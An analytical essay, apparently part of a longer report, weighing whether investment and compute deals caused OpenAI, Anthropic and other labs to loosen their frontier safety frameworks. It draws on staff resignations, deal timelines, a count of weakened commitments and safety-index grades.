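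John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research after Leike and left for Anthropic that August. He wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", but he did not mention the 20% pledge. His account is hard to reconcile with Leike's. OpenAI may have increased its support after the criticism, or Schulman may have wanted to leave politely.

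OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its four-year promise and announced no replacement pledge, so the promise is best classed as dropped. If the promise allowed OpenAI to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, the company had not yet fallen behind, but the team that was supposed to receive the compute no longer existed.

### The exit agreements

Until that month, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to say nothing. The company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise it or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. They would lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, if they refused to sign, and OpenAI could take it back if they signed and then broke the agreement.

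Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024, although he stood to lose about $1.7 million, most of his wealth. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI".

Vox published the terms in May. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never used it. Vox then obtained company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back equity, though he may not have read them closely. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism.

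Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Some of its severance agreements barred criticism of the company. After complaints in mid-2024, it said it was removing the clauses and would not enforce existing ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to use such clauses to discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

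Silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they were satisfied. Those who criticised the company later had less to lose, but many still owned shares in it.

### Kokotajlo's letter and the skipped reviews

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate structures are not enough to change this. They did not name a specific deal.

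Kokotajlo also told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. It skipped the safety approval as a distributor testing its own product, and nothing suggests that it used its rights as a shareholder or threatened to withhold money.

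Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another attempt to avoid a review. In sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no. But by Kahn's account, Murati was also among the executives who had refused Superalignment its extra chips, so she had not always sided with the safety researchers.

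Her testimony is more about honesty than money. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2023 she told staff she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI, and that Sutskever had similar doubts. Distrust of Altman may explain several of these resignations as much as any commercial pressure does.

### Brundage, Campbell and Adler

Miles Brundage announced his departure from OpenAI in October 2024, three weeks after the company's $6.6 billion funding round. He had worked there for more than six years and led a team that studied how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish and that he wanted to be independent. He concluded that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading lab, nor the world was ready for AGI.

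Brundage left OpenAI amicably and said it had offered to support his next project. He thought labs cut corners partly because their interests differ from society's and partly because each expects its rivals to cut them too. OpenAI disbanded his team too. Rosie Campbell, a team member, left soon afterwards and told colleagues she could not see a place to continue that kind of work inside the company.

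Musk's lawyers later called Campbell as a witness. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that the team had been particularly worried about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI. The team was the second safety team OpenAI had closed in six months. OpenAI probably didn't close it to save money, since a small policy group costs almost nothing compared with a training run. A company courting investors might find the team's criticisms inconvenient, but neither Brundage nor Campbell is on record as saying so.

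Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, also left late in 2024 and announced it in January. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble". He argued that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would feel pushed to speed up, because others could cut corners to catch up. This is close to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which developers can become careless without pressure from investors.

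In April 2025, Adler and 11 other former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case, arguing that OpenAI's nonprofit should keep control of the company. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, though the attorneys general probably influenced that decision more than the brief did. The Cognitive Revolution published *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview with Adler on the subject, the week of the announcement.

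Of the former employees' public objections, this one was the most closely connected to a financing deal. OpenAI's October 2024 investors had reportedly made their funding conditional on ending the nonprofit's control, which the 12 opposed. However, their argument was about control and the mission, and did not depend on showing that investors had demanded the change. Altman himself testified in May 2026 that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

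### February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led an Anthropic research team that worked on safeguards against misuse. His last day was 9 February 2026, three days before the company announced its $30 billion round and 15 days before it dropped its promise to pause. Staff had been able to read drafts of the new policy for months, so his departure may have been connected to it.

His farewell letter does not support this directly. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from a set of connected crises, not only AI, and that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not specify the pressures or mention the policy or the investors. He planned to study poetry. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that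 he had not been its head of safety.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, she wrote that AI is expensive to run and that she did not consider advertising unethical. She worried that advertisers would pay for ways to exploit what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs.

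OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig expected it to keep these promises at first, but she thought it was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules." Of all the people who resigned, she gave the clearest account of how a need for money could weaken a promise over time. Her account was a prediction, though, and it concerned privacy and manipulation, not the catastrophic risks in the Preparedness Framework.

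### Jacob Coxon and the former employees in Fortune's report

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training a model. He posted that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

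He had been at Anthropic for only four months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he could no longer gain from a higher valuation. He still owned OpenAI shares, which might have given him a reason to attack Anthropic, but he accused both companies.

The interview is more cautious than the posts. Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought staff were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped justify pushing ahead. The pressure he described came from competition, and he did not blame any investor or contract.

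Evan Hubinger, who remains at Anthropic as head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Dario Amodei also agreed with Coxon on most points, then set out his plan for pacing. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) concluded that Amodei and Coxon had always agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether a company that believed them should keep building.

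By November, Coxon was speaking at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed its shares. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. They said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff. Growth on that scale requires capital, but the growth itself could dilute a culture even if the money came without conditions.

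Adler, who now helps to run an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for labs, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of showing that a lab could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

### The causes they named

| Who | Left | What they had seen directly | Cause they named |
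|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher, OpenAI | April 2024 | Discussions of AGI policy; he heard of the Bing test from others | Lost trust in the leaders, who he thought were racing |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist, OpenAI | May 2024 | The board's dispute with Altman | None |
| Jan Leike, co-leader of Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | His team's shortage of compute | Compute, and products put ahead of safety |
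| John Schulman, co-founder, OpenAI | August 2024 | Alignment research after Leike left | Personal choice |
| Miles Brundage, head of AGI readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | Limits on his own publications | Independence and freedom to publish |
| Rosie Campbell, policy researcher, OpenAI | Late 2024 | The closure of her team | No place left for her work |
| Steven Adler, safety researcher, OpenAI | Late 2024 | Safety work at OpenAI | Competition |
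| Mrinank Sharma, safeguards researcher, Anthropic | February 2026 | Work on safeguards | Unspecified pressures, and his own plans |
| Zoë Hitzig, researcher, OpenAI | February 2026 | Pricing and early safety policies | Advertising revenue |
| Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher, Anthropic | September 2026 | Training at both labs | Competition |
| Three unnamed former employees, Anthropic | Not given | Life inside the company | Growth, as a strain on its culture |

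None of the ten named people said they left because of a funding round, a loan or a compute contract. Only Hitzig gave the company's need for revenue as her main reason. Leike's complaint about products is also commercial, and three others mainly described a race.

That count is weaker evidence against the influence of investors than it looks, because researchers rarely see financing contracts. Suppose investors had secretly weakened a safety promise at each lab, and each person who left had a one-in-ten chance of finding out and saying so. The chance that nobody spoke up would still be 43% for the eight OpenAI employees in the table and 81% for the two Anthropic employees. Someone who initially put the probability of such a deal at 50% should then lower it to about 30% for OpenAI, but only to 45% for Anthropic. These figures treat each person's silence as independent, but colleagues hear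 the same rumours, so their combined silence is even weaker evidence.

Senior staff were better placed to know about OpenAI's deals. Dario Amodei, whose private notes describe Microsoft's veto over a merger, was senior enough at OpenAI to take part in the negotiations. Sutskever, a director until November 2023, probably saw more of OpenAI's deals than anyone else in the table, but he said the least when he left.

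People who resign in public also tend to be more worried than their colleagues, and several went on to work for competitors or campaign for regulation. This biases their judgments more than their factual reports. Leike's opinion of OpenAI's culture might be unfair, but whether his team had the chips is a matter of fact.

### What the people who stayed own

Those who stay have a different bias. Anthropic's employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion when the company was listed. Divided equally among 5,000 people, that would be about $46 million each, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost each person $4.6 million on paper. The real distribution is very unequal, and the newest staff have little. Some employees plan to give much of the money away, which makes them less selfish, but their charities would still receive more if the share price is high.

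An employee with that much at stake may find it easier to believe that a safeguard is unnecessary. OpenAI's staff faced a similar conflict in November 2023, when Altman's dismissal put their share sale in doubt. Employees who criticise their employer while holding its shares are therefore unusually credible. Hubinger did so when he agreed with Coxon, and Drake Thomas did when he criticised how Anthropic had presented the old RSP.

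Anthropic has tried to hire people who would accept a financial loss for safety. Mills (2026) reported in August that one applicant remembered an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about trading revenue for safety. One of Mills's sources said Amodei has privately wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

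The question shows Anthropic takes the conflict seriously, but it is a weak test. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and the answer Anthropic wants is easy to guess. Even applicants who give that answer honestly do so before they own any shares. They may feel differently a few years later, when their shares are worth a fortune and a delay would reduce their value.

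## Whether the deals caused the revisions

Few of the people who resigned had seen a financing contract, so the argument that money weakened the frameworks often relies on timing. A lab raises money or signs a compute deal, then publishes a looser framework within weeks. These are the main framework revisions and deals since 2023.

| Date | Framework | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the RSP | |
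| 25 September 2023 | | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic |
| October 2023 | | Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion more in Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the beta Preparedness Framework | |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | |
| 2 October 2024 | | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | |
| November 2024 | | Amazon agrees to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic |
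| 21 January 2025 | | OpenAI and SoftBank announce Stargate |
| 3–20 February 2025 | First frameworks from Meta and xAI; Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | SoftBank agrees to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 (14 May) | OpenAI announces Stargate UAE |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI, first full revision | |
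| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | |
| Autumn 2025 | | OpenAI signs large chip and data-centre deals, and orders $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
| 31 December 2025 | xAI, second revision | |
| 12 February 2026 | | Anthropic raises $30 billion |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, versions 3.1 (2 April) and 3.2 (29 April); Meta, version 2 (8 April); Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April) | |
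| May 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.3 (26 May) | Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX |
| June 2026 | xAI, third revision (30 June) | SpaceX, xAI's owner, raises $75 billion by listing its shares |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | |
| Later in 2026 than February | | Anthropic raises $65 billion |
| November 2026 | | Anthropic lists its shares; OpenAI signs four agreements in Abu Dhabi |

Some revisions followed deals closely enough to look suspicious, but other gaps just as short are probably coincidental. OpenAI revised its framework 15 days after the SoftBank deal, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause 12 days after announcing its $30 billion round. But Anthropic also published version 2.1 of its safety policy on the day SoftBank agreed to invest in OpenAI. Meta and Google DeepMind published frameworks 13 and 14 days after the Stargate announcement, and neither was a partner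 in it.

### How often dates coincide by chance

If a lab signs 12 large deals a year on random dates, a revision has about a 60% chance of falling within 14 days of a deal by coincidence. The 28 days around the revision contain an average of 12 × 28/365 = 0.92 deals, so the chance that they contain none is e^−0.92, or about 40%. With four deals a year, the average is 0.31, the chance of none is 74%, and the chance of a coincidence is 26%.

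A lab that revises its framework often will almost certainly publish a revision close to a deal at some point, even if the two are unrelated. Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times. At four deals a year, there is a 91% chance that at least one of eight revisions would fall within 14 days of a deal by coincidence, and on average about two would. In fact, at least two did. Version 3.0 was one, and the other was version 3.2 or 3.3, because the SpaceX deal was in May 2026 and every day of that month is within 14 days of one of them. Version 3.2 mostly tightened the policy, so a nearby deal does not predict whether a revision will loosen or tighten it.

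The length of the period also matters, because OpenAI's 15-day gap falls just outside it. A 30-day limit would include that gap but raise the chance of a coincidence to 86% for a lab with 12 deals a year and 48% for a lab with four.

A short gap between a deal and a revision should therefore change one's mind only a little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that money drove a revision, and that a revision driven by money would always come within 14 days of a deal. Learning that the revision did come within 14 days of a deal should raise the 30% to 42% if the lab signs 12 deals a year, or to 62% if it signs four. Even these figures are too high, because labs take months to write a framework. If only half of money-driven revisions came within 14 days of a deal, a short gap at the lab with 12 deals a year would be slight evidence against money as the cause.

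### Google DeepMind and Meta

A better test is to look at labs that do not depend on outside investors. Google funds Google DeepMind, and Meta funds its AI work largely from advertising revenue. Both compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google and Meta had kept their safety commitments while OpenAI and Anthropic loosened theirs, dependence on outside capital would be the obvious explanation.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without extra protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Early-warning tests should flag a model before it reaches one. If a model reaches one, Google must write a safety case and can release the model to the public only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable.

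In its review, Google may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. It may also judge its security adequate because it matches what others apply to similar models. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that the provision on rivals' models was new in version 3.0, five months after OpenAI adopted its competitor clause. OpenAI must publicly admit to using its clause and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google's framework has neither requirement, so the looser clause came from a lab with a rich parent company.

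Google requires safeguards against misuse for public release, but "not internal deployment or further development." The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concludes that Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its safety framework. A weak form remains, because Google still requires adequate security for a dangerous model's weights before it develops the model further.

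Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 for Google and called it "our most comprehensive approach yet". It added a risk area for manipulation but made some existing promises vaguer. One threshold previously used a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is harder to check.

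Google improved its framework in version 3.1 by adding lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and by recommending stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at GovAI, called the update a meaningful improvement but criticised the new governance section for not explaining who can block a release.

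Meta's revision is harder to classify. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) labelled its highest level of risk "Stop development" and the next highest "Do not release". In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced these labels with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The Future of Life Institute counts the change as backsliding on a pause commitment.

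Meta's duties changed less than the labels did. Under the old version, Meta would stop developing a critical model until it had identified adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it can continue only once safeguards are "defined, implemented and validated", which is arguably stricter. But the table summarising the levels requires only that catastrophic risks stay "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable.

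Meta also made the critical level easier to reach. A model used to be critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Now it is also critical if continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. The old framework covered only harms that nobody could cause with existing tools. Read literally, this counted a rival's AI model as an existing tool, so a rival's release could have removed a danger from the framework. The new version excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison with existing tools, which removes most of this implicit exception for competitors' releases. Meta moved in the opposite direction from Google on this point.

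Meta added loss of control as a risk and promised its head of alignment and risk enough staff, money and compute for "state-of-the-art" work, though it gave no figures. It kept a qualification that security for critical models must be "commercially practicable", but a company can weigh safety against profit without an investor or lender asking it to.

### xAI

xAI raised money from outside investors before SpaceX bought it. It has revised its framework without publishing any account of the changes. Zhu found that the August 2025 version weakened a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards.

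Legal requirements seem to explain the later revisions better than money does. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) declares that it complies with California's SB 53 and is dated one day before that law took effect. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) came out in June, the same month as SpaceX's record listing and shortly before the European Union could start imposing fines. The fines are the better explanation, because the framework takes its list of risks and much of its vocabulary from the European code of practice.

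In that version, xAI promises to proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Its rules for deciding this contain no competitor clause, but they also contain no numerical limits, whereas xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) had promised to outline "quantitative thresholds". Without a fixed standard, it would be difficult to show that xAI had broken its promise.

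### A count of weakened promises

Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured revisions more systematically by comparing 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions and tracing each commitment from the older text to the newer one. He counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what the commitment covers, who must act or how strong the duty is. About three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

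Adding up his figures by company gives a comparison between labs that rely on investors and labs that do not.

| Lab | Who pays | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside investors | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| Anthropic | Outside investors | 103 | 14 | 88% |
| xAI | Investors, then SpaceX | 43 | 23 | 65% |
| Microsoft | Its own business | 9 | 4 | 69% |
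| Google DeepMind | Google | 23 | 17 | 58% |
| Meta | Its own business | 11 | 13 | 46% |

OpenAI and Anthropic together weakened 89% of the promises they materially changed, compared with 53% for Google DeepMind and Meta. This is the best statistical evidence for the capital explanation. Counting new promises as improvements lowers the shares to 64% and 24%, but the gap remains.

The gap may have other causes, though. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the first frameworks and promised more, so they had more to take back. The Future of Life Institute still grades their frameworks above any it grades from the other four labs. The revisions also came at different times. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from 2025, weakened 71% of the promises it changed, while the more balanced revisions by Google and Meta came in April 2026, when new laws were pushing companies to write fuller documents. Zhu also left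 most of Anthropic's smaller revisions, including version 3.2, out of this count. With so few labs, one unusual company can shift the result.

The coding has weaknesses. Zhu used Claude models for both the first pass and the checks, and no other person coded the texts independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied, although the results are hardly favorable to it. The count also weights a small wording change the same as the removal of a commitment to pause.

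Zhu mainly studied whether labs disclose their changes. A reader of the lab's own account could not fully identify 64% of the material changes, and could find no trace of 30%. Labs left weakened promises unexplained more often than strengthened ones, by 70% to 52% on the stricter measure. Zhu does not infer that labs meant to hide anything, since the people who write the summaries may care most about what is new. He argues for a law that would make labs list every change. His results mean that a lab's stated reasons cover only some of its changes.

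In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored frameworks against 65 criteria from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores measure how good a framework is at one moment, but they cannot by themselves establish why a company changed it.

### The July 2026 index and the White House commitments

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts graded against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their marks.

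| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The index concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Two of the four don't need outside investors. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That retreat may have made later ones easier, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted their competitor clauses months before Anthropic published version 3.0.

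The institute campaigns against what it sees as reckless AI development, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. The views of the institute and panel probably affect the grades more than the finding on pauses, which anyone can check against the companies' texts. Meta's text supports that finding less clearly than the others do. The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's two training pauses.

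An earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last with 13%, so wealth does not guarantee a high score.

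But the study measured disclosure as much as conduct, because a company that did the work without publishing evidence scored zero. The academics who ran it favour more transparency and defended this choice. The scoring particularly affects the result on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%, because companies have reason both to guard such valuable property well and to say little about how they do it. Most of the commitments also demanded little of companies compared with a pause, so they are a weak test.

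### Five explanations

Competition best explains what the labs have in common. Anthropic added a competitor clause in October 2024, OpenAI in April 2025 and Google DeepMind in September 2025, regardless of who funded them, as the race model predicts. The Future of Life Institute also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, but only if other companies stopped at the same time. Competition does not explain everything, since Anthropic already had rivals when it promised in 2023 to pause alone, and Meta made its framework less dependent on rivals while trying to catch up with them.

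A need for capital could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic weakened a larger share of their promises and adopted competitor clauses before Google did. It explains the timing of version 3.0 less well, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause just after raising enough money to be more independent. The stock market listing now provides another test. Anthropic has far more cash and its founders control the shareholder vote, so if a shortage of money was the main obstacle, it could restore a pause commitment that does not depend on what rivals do. Its planned policy on the pace of AI development, due in January 2027, will be an early sign of whether it will.

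Labs may have changed their promises when they did because they were approaching the thresholds. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before it had to meet it, and gave up its pause commitment before reaching the levels where a pause would have cost most. Meta published its new framework together with a safety report on Muse Spark, a new model it judged acceptable under that framework. Labs closer to the thresholds would also have more reason to loosen their promises, which could partly explain why OpenAI and Anthropic differ from the other labs. However, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and accepted expensive duties as a result, which counts against this explanation.

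If labs revised their commitments because of what they had learned, they would probably strengthen some promises and weaken others. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Meta's revision fit this pattern, with slightly more promises strengthened than weakened. Anthropic's version 2.0 fits it less well than the company's account of a year's testing suggests, since Zhu counted 47 promises weakened and 10 strengthened. Many of the weakened promises may have been procedures that had proved impractical, but learning alone would be unlikely to produce changes that favour the lab so consistently.

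Politics has encouraged companies both to weaken and to strengthen their commitments. Anthropic blamed weak government interest in safety for part of its retreat, while state and European laws led companies to add reports and new categories of risk. Politics therefore explains the additions better than the removal of commitments to pause. Zhu found that, among the revisions companies explained publicly, 78% of those made before SB 53 took effect weakened promises, compared with 72% of those made afterwards, a small difference given how few revisions there were.

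Competition is therefore the most likely main reason labs weakened their commitments to pause, and being close to thresholds probably affected when they did so. Dependence on capital may have made both pressures harder to resist, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic, but its effect is hard to separate from competition's.

### Ranking the evidence on money

Evidence about the influence of money varies greatly in strength, from written terms at the top to close dates at the bottom.

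| Kind of evidence | Best example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Published deal terms | SoftBank would invest up to $20 billion less if OpenAI kept its profit caps | Money pushed OpenAI to change its structure |
| Deal terms known from private notes or the press | Microsoft's reported veto over a merger with a careful rival | An investor gained power over a safety promise |
| A leader's private explanation | Amodei's message to staff about Gulf investment | Anthropic compromised a principle for capital, partly because rivals had |
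| Testimony from staff | Leike's account of his team's shortage of compute | Products took priority over safety research, for reasons he could not fully see |
| Comparison between labs | Google DeepMind added a competitor clause without needing investors | Competition can loosen a framework on its own |
| Incentives | Take-or-pay contracts make a long withdrawal more expensive | Money could weaken a promise |
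| Close dates | Anthropic's funding round and version 3.0, 12 days apart | Very little |

The strongest evidence that the deals caused the revisions concerns company structure, a merger promise and the choice of investors. No known contract required a lab to loosen its tests, safeguards or pause commitment. The argument that capital influenced those revisions relies first on what staff observed, then on comparisons and incentives. Most contracts are secret, so the failure to find such a clause is only moderate evidence that none exists.
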